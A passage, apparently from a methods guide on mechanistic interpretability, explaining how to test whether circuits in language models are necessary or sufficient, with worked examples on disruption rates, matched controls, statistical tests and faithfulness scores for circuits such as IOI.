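The output is unchanged when all four places receive the same input. The researcher corrupts one path by changing one copy of the input. Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The intact output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Corrupting x₃, the path through both layers, reduces it to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Corrupting x₁, the path through f₀ alone, reduces it to 10. Overwriting f₀ as a node corrupts both paths and reduces the output to 2, but this total drop of 10 doesn't show that 8 comes from the path through both layers and 2 from the path through f₀ alone.

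In this framework a hypothesis is a set of paths that supposedly matter. Those paths get the clean input x_r, and all the others get a corrupted input x_c. If G_H is the resulting output and δ is a measure of how far two outputs differ, then

average unexplained effect = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

Dividing this by the effect of corrupting every path, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the proportion explained.

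Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a version of this score on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. In the standard account, a head in the first layer passes the induction head information about which token came before each position, and the induction head gets everything else directly from the tokens. The paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding more paths step by step raised the figure to 73.5%. One reason for the gap was that one of the heads also promoted tokens that had occurred earlier, regardless of which tokens came before them.

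Such a test measures sufficiency. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, if a behaviour depended on a majority vote among identical components, the paths through any majority would leave nothing unexplained. To test necessity, a researcher can instead corrupt only the paths in question and keep all the others clean. A large unexplained effect is then evidence that those paths are necessary.

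### Noising and denoising

Wang and colleagues put corrupted activations into a clean run, which is called noising and tests what is necessary to maintain a behaviour. The reverse, denoising, puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests what is enough to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two to produce "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, since corrupting any of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. With path patching, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head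 then passes its result to the neuron without further patching. If the researcher instead starts with a clean run and corrupts everything else, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean, for a total of three connections.

The two directions can also give very different effect sizes for the same component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write them as

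noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run, component corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run, component clean) − Y(corrupted run)

where Y is the logit difference. They call the noising effect minus the denoising effect the interaction. It is zero if the component's influence and that of the rest of the model simply add up in the later layers. Over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, head 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.575, the highest of all heads, and a noising effect of 0.294, which put it twelfth. Later heads were free to respond in these experiments, unlike in path patching.

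How much the noising and denoising rankings disagree depends on the prompts. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but at 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. Noising is the relevant test of whether a head is necessary, and a high denoising score does not show that it is.

### Patching and deleting depend on different quantities

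Even within a single run direction, copying in another prompt's activation can give a different verdict from deleting the activation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model with a yes-or-no decision. Several components, which he calls carriers, each add a term to a score:

s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

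Here αᵢ(x) is the strength of carrier i on prompt x, βᵢ is its fixed weight, s₀(x) is everything else, and the sign of s(x) is the decision. Let x_A be a donor prompt with a positive score and x_B the prompt under test, with a negative one. Then

patching carrier i changes s(x_B) by βᵢ(αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B))

ablating carrier i changes s(x_B) by −βᵢαᵢ(x_B)

Ablation here means setting the carrier to zero, so its effect depends only on the carrier's strength on x_B. The effect of patching depends on how much the carrier differs between the two prompts, so either effect can be larger than the other. If the carrier has the same large strength on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but ablating it may change the decision. Patching may change the decision when the carrier's strength is zero on x_B and large on x_A, but ablation then does nothing. Ablating by inserting the donor's activation is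 the same as patching.

Khemais then builds a case with any number n ≥ 2 of parallel carriers. Each has β = 1 and a strength of −0.5 on x_B and 1 on x_A, and s₀ = n/2 − 1 on both prompts, so that s(x_B) = −1. Patching one carrier adds 1.5 to the score, and ablating one adds 0.5. For four carriers, the results on x_B are:

| Intervention | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Right |
| Patch any one carrier | 0.5 | Wrong |
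| Ablate any one carrier | −0.5 | Right |
| Ablate any three carriers | 0.5 | Wrong |

Patching any one carrier is sufficient to change the decision, and no carrier is necessary when ablated alone. However, a single carrier is not sufficient to sustain the right decision, since ablating the other three makes the decision wrong.

The theorem assumes that the contributions are additive and that nothing else responds to the ablation. Real transformers violate both assumptions to some degree, because an MLP block's input includes the output of the heads before it. The pattern still appeared in a small transformer that Khemais trained on a lookup task. Patching the output of one MLP block flipped the answer 85% of the time, but ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57% of answers correct.

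### What a path result supports

The result for head 9.9 supports the fairly narrow claim that, with the other heads held at their clean outputs, the average logit difference on IOI sentences depends on whether the information 9.9 sends to the output is about the names in the sentence or three unrelated names. The effect might change if the other heads had different outputs.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, checked this possibility on the IOI circuit. They measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output, then changed an S-inhibition head and measured the effect again. In the median run, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest shift within a run had a median of 17.4%. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small shifts. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with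 control heads was inconclusive. They also set the name mover's output by hand, so the test leaves out the main way S-inhibition heads act, which is by changing the name movers' output. The large interaction for head 9.9 is compatible with these small shifts, since it comes from changing the whole prompt rather than one earlier head.

A sender can also affect the answer through several routes, which may work in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 influence the S-inhibition heads through both their values and their keys, apparently with opposite effects on the logit difference. Patching only the connection to the values would make these heads look more helpful than they are overall. Finding no effect through one connection would not rule out effects through the others. To learn whether the answer depends on head 3.0, a researcher still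 has to ablate the head's entire output and count how many answers change.

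## Calculating a disruption rate and comparing it with controls

Counting changed answers takes a set of prompts, a rule for what counts as the model's answer, and two runs of each prompt, one intact and one with the ablation. Let R be the set of prompts that the intact model gets right, and let C be the circuit. The disruption rate is

D(C) = (number of prompts in R on which ablating C changes the answer) / (number of prompts in R)

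"Disruption rate" has no settled definition, and most researchers report a similar measure under another name. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses "flip rate", and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* uses "prediction flip rate". Li and Subramani report drops in accuracy. An older related measure, comprehensiveness, comes from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that pick out parts of a text as the reason for their answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes comprehensiveness as the change in the model's confidence when those parts are removed from the text. It therefore measures the effect of removing words rather than components of the model.

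These measures can give different results. Suppose the intact model answers r of n prompts correctly. Ablation makes b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right, and it replaces w wrong answers with other wrong ones.

| Measure | Formula | Effect of a wrong answer becoming right |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption rate | b / r | None |
| Flip rate over all prompts | (b + c + w) / n | Raises it |
| Accuracy drop | (b − c) / n | Lowers it |
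| Relative accuracy drop | (b − c) / r | Lowers it |

If an ablation breaks 20 right answers and repairs 20 wrong ones, accuracy doesn't change at all, although the circuit clearly affected the answers.

### Choosing the prompts

The disruption rate includes only prompts that the intact model gets right, because the others can't show whether it needed the circuit to answer correctly. The researcher still has to decide what counts as right. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, one rule requires the model to give the right name a higher probability than the other name, and another requires the right name to be its top prediction. If ablation makes the model continue "John gave a drink to" with "the", the answer is wrong under the second rule but may still be right under the first.

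A model can get some answers right by guessing. Li and Subramani's Boolean logic task has two possible answers, and their intact models got between 57% and 88% of the prompts right. If an ablation left a model guessing at random, only about half of its right answers would change, so a disruption rate near 50% on such a task can mean a total loss of the ability. With four equally likely options, the rate would be about 75%.

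Filters that depend on the ablated run need more care. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines a direction in the residual stream associated with models giving up their answers. Ablating the direction also changed some of the models' initial answers, so the comparison includes only questions they initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This filter is reasonable when the behaviour being studied comes in a later turn. In a task with a single answer, it would discard every disrupted prompt, so the rate would always be zero.

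The prompts should also differ from those used to find the circuit. A search that ranks many heads by their effect will favour heads whose effect happened to be large on the search prompts, so results on those prompts will overstate the importance of the chosen heads. Li and Subramani searched on 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small on one half and tested them on the other. Selection probably did little harm there, because the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves correlated at 0.974, but Huang needed the held-out prompts to check this.

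### Reporting the margin beside the rate

A disruption rate counts only the ablations that change the model's answer. An ablation that halved the logit difference on a typical IOI prompt would not count, because "Mary" would still be about six times as probable as "John". Researchers should therefore report the change in margin as well. In the aircraft classifier, suppressing single features changed no predictions but lowered the margin by 0.113 on average, while suppressing random features barely changed it. The features did contribute to the decision, but an effect this small is poor evidence that the classifier needs any one of them.

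In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so its confidence could fall considerably before many answers changed. It got none of 200 arithmetic problems right, so the disruption rate had a denominator of zero and was undefined. The log probability of the right answer could still rise or fall on both tasks, and Huang used it to select and test the heads.

When margins are small, even a slight disturbance can change many answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating the same 16 SAE features produced flip rates between 0.014 and 0.243 in the ten categories of statements where it had any effect. The paper suggests that the model was more confident in some categories than others before the ablation. A higher flip rate on one set of prompts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the circuit there.

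The rate also doesn't always rise as the ablated set grows, so the rate for one set can't be used to infer the rate for a larger or smaller one. In another experiment from the same paper, on Gemma 2 9B, the flip rate reached 0.31 with 96 features ablated and fell to 0.10 with all 126. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a problem this causes for bisection, which looks for the smallest disruptive set by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. Bisection assumes that if removing k components changes a prediction, removing more will change it too. Where that assumption failed, the results for individual predictions were wrong even though the medians looked correct.

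### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 held-out prompts correctly. Ablating the circuit changes 63 of those 180 answers. Ablating a matched control, a random set with the same number and kinds of components, changes 9. No wrong answer becomes right in either case.

| | Circuit ablated | Control ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that changed | 63 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Disruption rate | 35% | 5% |
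| 95% Wilson interval | 28% to 42% | 3% to 9% |
| Accuracy on all 200 prompts | 58.5% | 85.5% |

The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion, and it remains usable when the proportion is close to zero. For example, if an ablation changed none of 50 right answers, the interval would still extend to about 7%.

Li and Subramani's score for necessity subtracts the damage done by the control:

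necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Here the score is (0.855 − 0.585) / 0.90 = 0.30. This equals the difference between the two disruption rates only because no wrong answer became right. If ablating the circuit had corrected 6 of the 20 wrong answers, accuracy would have been 61.5% and the score about 0.27, but the disruption rate would still have been 35%.

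Both ablations use the same prompts, so the comparison should be paired. Suppose 6 of the 180 answers change under both ablations, 57 only when the circuit is ablated, and 3 only when the control is. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses just the 60 prompts on which the ablations differ. If the circuit and the control were equally disruptive, those 60 should split roughly evenly, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 57 to 3 would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in disruption rates is 23 to 37 percentage points.

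Comparing separate intervals for the rates before and after ablation can be misleading. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measures how often a model relies on names as a shortcut when the names have been swapped. Ablating the ten heads with the largest name effect lowered this rate from 75.0% (95% interval 67.8% to 81.1%) to 66.9% (59.3% to 73.7%). The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the change was due to chance, because neither interval takes into account which items changed. If most of the changes went in the same direction, a paired test could still detect a difference. For margins, researchers can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to test whether their copying circuits were necessary. Accuracy after ablation was 0.0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and 0.44% for the other six.

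All these calculations assume independent prompts. IOI prompts that share a template may succeed or fail together, so 180 right answers from 15 templates could carry less information than 180 unrelated ones. The study of capitulation had five episodes per question and accounted for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. It resampled whole questions, rather than single episodes, 2,000 times. An IOI researcher could resample whole templates in the same way, although 15 templates are few for a bootstrap.

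### Choosing matched controls

A disruption rate can't be negative, so even a harmless disturbance will produce a positive rate if it changes the outcome on a few borderline prompts. The control estimates how much of the damage would follow from removing any comparable part of the model. In *Circuit Condensation*, which trained models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, removing all of a circuit's edges reduced median accuracy on IOI to 0.52, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98.

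A control should usually match the circuit in the type and depth of its components, as well as their number. An MLP block usually does more than a single head, so a control for a circuit of eight heads and two MLP blocks should also contain eight heads and two MLP blocks. Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the model, so Huang used one control drawn from all heads and another drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Ablating a selected head lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. Huang ablated the heads one at a time, so these averages don't measure the effect of removing all five together.

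How controls should be matched depends on the unit being ablated. For circuits made of edges, Shi and colleagues used random paths from input to output as controls, because a scattered set of edges might carry no signal. For SAE features, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) matched controls on how often and how strongly the features were active. The capitulation study also ablated a direction that had failed its earlier validation checks. If ablating such a direction changes the behaviour, the intervention is probably disturbing the model generally.

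A single random set can be unusually harmless or unusually harmful, so the researcher needs many. If the researcher draws B control sets and k of them do at least as much damage as the circuit, a one-sided p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Huang drew 1,000 sets of each kind, and none had as large an effect as the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) and *Deneb-Vritra* averaged results over five random sets of heads at each size. Five sets are enough for a rough baseline, but the smallest p-value they can give by this formula is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. McNemar's test doesn't remove this requirement, because it measures the uncertainty from sampling prompts for a single control and leaves out the variation between controls.

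### Necessary circuits that are not specific

Li and Subramani measured necessity on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They tested five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

Li and Subramani found the circuits with two methods that estimate the effect of patching every component without patching each one separately. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) takes the difference between a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the right answer's log probability, averaged over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) uses a similar product but changes the rules for calculating the gradient.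 In the main experiments, they kept the top 10% of components on each of the 1,000 search prompts. The task's circuit contained every component kept on at least half of the prompts. They then repeated the process with single MLP neurons.

High necessity doesn't mean that a circuit is specific to its task, since a component may matter for IOI only because it matters for everything. Li and Subramani therefore calculated a specificity gap for each task. This is the accuracy drop from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop on the same task from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The averages over models and tasks were:

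| Units and search method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

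Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were necessary for every task except Boolean logic, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The search method mattered more than the type of ablation, since the average necessity of these circuits was four to five times as high when they were found with EAP-IG as when they were found with RelP.

Neuron circuits were much more specific than circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but less consistent from prompt to prompt. For heads and MLP blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. For neurons, it covered 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively.

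The lack of specificity comes largely from overlap between circuits. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average pairwise overlap of 0.56. Circuits that the two search methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

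Having so many MLP blocks in a circuit also makes it hard to find a matching control. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains about 24 of them. Li and Subramani define the control as a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type, but no such set exists here because only about two MLP blocks remain outside. The circuit may be necessary mainly because a model works badly without most of its MLP blocks. Circuits this large relative to the model need a different kind of control, such as another task's circuit.

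An important circuit can also score low because ablating the control does a lot of damage. Li and Subramani ran their test on training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP blocks. Late in training, the model answered 93–98% of the colour questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 28–30% when they ablated a circuit based on the top 30% of components, and to 38–63% when they ablated a matched control. For circuits based on the top 10%, ablating the control did as much damage as ablating the circuit. Researchers should therefore report the raw accuracy after each ablation alongside the score.

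Necessity can also be low because a circuit pooled over many prompts may leave out the parts that determine the answer on each one. Li and Subramani found that ablating the neurons that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 SAE features that recurred across prompts also left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

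Neuroscientists test for specificity with a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends the same design for circuits. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could use the IOI circuit and the circuit for greater-than, a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The researcher would ablate each circuit separately and test the model on both tasks each time. If each ablation impaired only its own circuit's task, general damage would be unlikely to explain the results.

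It is harder to show that heads affect one task specifically than to show that they have a larger effect than controls. Huang subtracted the selected heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274), although the selected heads still had a much larger effect on copying than the controls did. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

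### Formal tests on six circuits

Shi and colleagues turned such comparisons into hypothesis tests. Their independence test applies the strict standard of necessity described earlier. They measured the dependence between the intact and ablated models' scores across prompts, then shuffled one set of scores many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance. A small p-value means the ablated model retained some information about the task, so the circuit fails the test.

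Their test of partial necessity is closer to a matched control. They drew 100 random circuits of the same size and counted how many did less damage than the proposed circuit when removed. To pass, the proposed circuit had to be significantly more damaging than 90% of random circuits at the 5% level, which means doing more damage than at least 96 of the 100. They drew the random circuits either from the rest of the model, to test whether the circuit's edges matter more than other edges, or from the whole model, including the proposed circuit, to test whether a random choice of edges could have done as much damage.

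Shi and colleagues tested the four circuits from trained transformers and two synthetic circuits from compiled transformers. The correct edges of the synthetic circuits were known in advance. The table also includes two tests that don't measure necessity. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt, and the minimality test requires the circuit to have no superfluous edges.

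| Circuit | Independence | Partial necessity, controls from the rest of the model | Partial necessity, controls from the whole model | Equivalence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: reverse a sequence | Pass | – | – | Pass | Pass |
| Synthetic: share of "x" characters | Pass | – | – | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
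| Greater-than | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring (next argument name in Python documentation) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Conflicting results |

The results for the synthetic circuits are reassuring because those circuits should pass. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random edges from elsewhere in the model, so even the circuits that fail the strict test contain something important. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal, because the paper reports a pass in its main results and a fail in an appendix.

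Passing the independence test means only that the test found no significant dependence. With few prompts, the test can miss a real dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens. The induction circuit (p = 0.669) and the IOI circuit (p = 0.01) both had a measured dependence of 0.001, to three decimal places, though the two tasks use different scores.

One result shows a limit of random controls. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating just the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. A possible explanation is that replacing every activation gives the model's ordinary output on the corrupted prompt, which for IOI favours neither name, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations can push the model towards the wrong name. Shi and colleagues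 concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially with this type of replacement.

### A procedure for the comparison

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I1 — Necessity*, part of an online guide to testing interpretability claims, asks for at least two ablation methods, at least 30 to 50 prompts and an estimate of variance. That number of prompts is adequate for detecting a large effect but not for measuring one precisely. If 18 of 50 right answers change, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 50%. A fuller procedure is:

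1. Find the circuit on one set of prompts, then fix the circuit, the answer rule and the replacement value before examining a second set.
2. Run the intact model on the second set and keep the prompts it gets right for the disruption rate. Keep the results for the others too, since accuracy and the necessity score need them.
3. Draw at least 19 control sets, and preferably 100 or more, from outside the circuit. Match the number of components of each type and, where possible, their layers. If too few components remain, report the mismatch.
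4. Ablate the circuit and every control in the same way on the same prompts. Record each answer and margin.
5. Report the circuit's disruption rate with its interval, the median and range of the control rates, the change in margin and the accuracy after each ablation.
6. Rank the circuit against the controls to get a p-value. For a single comparison, such as the circuit against another task's circuit, use McNemar's test for answers and the Wilcoxon test for margins. If prompts share templates, resample whole templates.
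7. Repeat the experiment with a second replacement value and new random seeds for the prompts and controls. If the circuit search itself involves randomness, repeat that as well, and report the spread between runs instead of the best one.
8. Test the ablated model on at least one unrelated task that the intact model can do, and ablate that task's circuit for comparison.

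## What faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores say about necessity

Papers that present a new circuit usually report a faithfulness score rather than a disruption rate. To get this score, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives, so it measures sufficiency. Wang and colleagues reported it for the IOI circuit, along with completeness and minimality. Later papers use the same three terms for somewhat different measurements, only some of which provide evidence about necessity.

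### The three original criteria

Let F(C) be the average logit difference on IOI prompts when the heads in circuit C run normally and all other heads are mean-ablated. F(M) is the same average for the intact model, and C∖K is the circuit without the heads in some set K. A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference.

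A circuit is complete if it also stays close to the model when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

In the earlier example of a model with two routes, a circuit containing only A1 and A2 is faithful but incomplete. If K contains both heads, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still answers correctly through the second route, so the gap is large.

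A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole groups such as the name movers, and ran a greedy search that built up K head by head to make the gap as large as possible. The gaps were small for the random subsets and the groups, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues did not explain them. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion as they defined it.

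If K is empty, the gap is the faithfulness score. If K is the whole circuit, the gap is |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which tests necessity by comparing the model without the circuit to a model with every head ablated. A circuit that passed for every K would be both sufficient and necessary, but randomly sampling K can easily miss the necessity test, since a random subset of 26 heads contains about 13 of them.

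Minimality asks whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit heads for which

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Every head in the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some K. This threshold is low, about 0.04 against an original logit difference of 3.56. The criterion is also lenient because a head only has to pass for one K. If a circuit contains both routes from the example, A1 passes because the circuit needs it once the second route is removed, even though A1 is unnecessary in the intact model. The rest of the model also stays ablated throughout the test.

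In larger models, a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without its parts being necessary for it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how three models with three to four billion parameters learn from a few examples to use invented words as labels for sentences. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to its label, and none of them carries more than 5% of the effect. The circuit's named heads could reproduce the behaviour alone, yet ablating six of them did no more than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

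### A second meaning of completeness

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put faithfulness on a scale that starts from the fully ablated model. If m is the task score, usually a logit difference, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

They measured completeness by applying the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

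A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, as *RelP* (2025) also states, so a lower completeness score is better. The completeness score expresses as a fraction the necessity test from Wang and colleagues' criterion, in which K is the whole circuit. One minus completeness is the share of the behaviour that removing the circuit destroys. If m(∅) is zero, this share equals the necessity score (G − G′) / G that Yao and colleagues used for verb agreement.

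Suppose a researcher measures these average logit differences:

| What runs normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole model, m(M) | 4.5 |
| Only the circuit, m(C) | 4.1 |
| Everything except the circuit, m(M∖C) | 3.3 |
| Nothing, m(∅) | 0.5 |

Faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.90, and completeness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.70. The circuit alone produces 90% of the behaviour, but removing it reduces the behaviour by only 30%.

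If the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the model added up, faithfulness and completeness would sum to 1, so a faithfulness of 0.90 would mean a completeness of 0.10. Here they sum to 1.60, which suggests that the circuit and the rest can partly substitute for each other. In the two-route model, the pair A1 and A2 would score 1 on both measures, while the pair A1 and B1, which is necessary but not sufficient, would score 0 on both.

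Papers also differ in the terms they use. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses "comprehensiveness" for tests that ablate the circuit's edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "necessity" for the accuracy that remains after ablation, so a lower value means a more necessary circuit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. Readers therefore need to check which part of the model the researchers ablated.

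Marks and colleagues applied both scores to verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 100 SAE features and related nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, but getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds. Removing a few nodes can change the behaviour far more than keeping only those nodes preserves it. For example, a circuit of 86 nodes for one sentence type had a faithfulness of only 0.21. All the faithfulness scores leave out the earliest layers, whose components respond to specific words and so may not carry over to test sentences with different words.

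The large advantage of features over neurons depended partly on what counted as a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Marks and colleagues had treated the coordinates of each MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the units inside the block, before its final matrix mixes them, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of ranking the units, about 200 neurons had nearly perfect scores on both measures. This is good evidence that the neurons are necessary on these sentences, but completeness has no matched control, so it can't show that they matter only for verb agreement.

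### Why a faithful circuit may be unnecessary

A faithfulness test never ablates the circuit, so it doesn't measure what the model would do without it. Wang and colleagues built a simpler version of their IOI circuit that left out the backup heads and the two heads that make the right answer less likely. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete version's was 0.46 away. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have been the better explanation. But removing random subsets and whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, because the model kept working after removals that broke the circuit.

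A faithful circuit can also contain a great deal that a given prompt doesn't need. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for one circuit for both. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to recall the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, each circuit kept the top 5% of edges:

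| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was as faithful on addition as the circuit found for addition alone. However, 55% of its edges were only in the entity binding circuit, and just 15% were only in the addition circuit. A researcher who had unknowingly mixed two mechanisms could not tell from the faithfulness score.

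The remedy is to run the second test as well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models with few nonzero weights, first mean-ablates everything outside each proposed circuit. It then ablates the circuit itself and confirms that performance collapses.

### Re-measuring the IOI and docstring circuits

Even as a measure of sufficiency, a faithfulness score depends heavily on how the experiment is done. Miller and colleagues re-measured the IOI circuit while varying some of the six choices that define an ablation. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the circuit. In the setting that best matched the original hypothesis, Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside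 the circuit, at the token positions it specifies. The median score was then well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically produced a larger logit difference in favor of the correct name than the whole model did.

Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for ablating heads. Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered the scores, and averaging the replacement activations over more prompts raised them. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven prompts per template for those averages.

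The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on their circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average partly reflected very high and very low scores cancelling out.

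The docstring circuit, found in a four-layer model, was just as sensitive. Its discoverers had also specified edges and token positions but tested whole heads at all positions. Ablating edges gave much better results with mean activations than with resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to its stated positions lowered the scores sharply, which suggests that important computation happens elsewhere in the prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* later measured normalised faithfulness for both circuits, and for two IOI circuits found by automated search, with three kinds of replacement:

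| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, found by Conmy and colleagues' search | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, found by training a mask over edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

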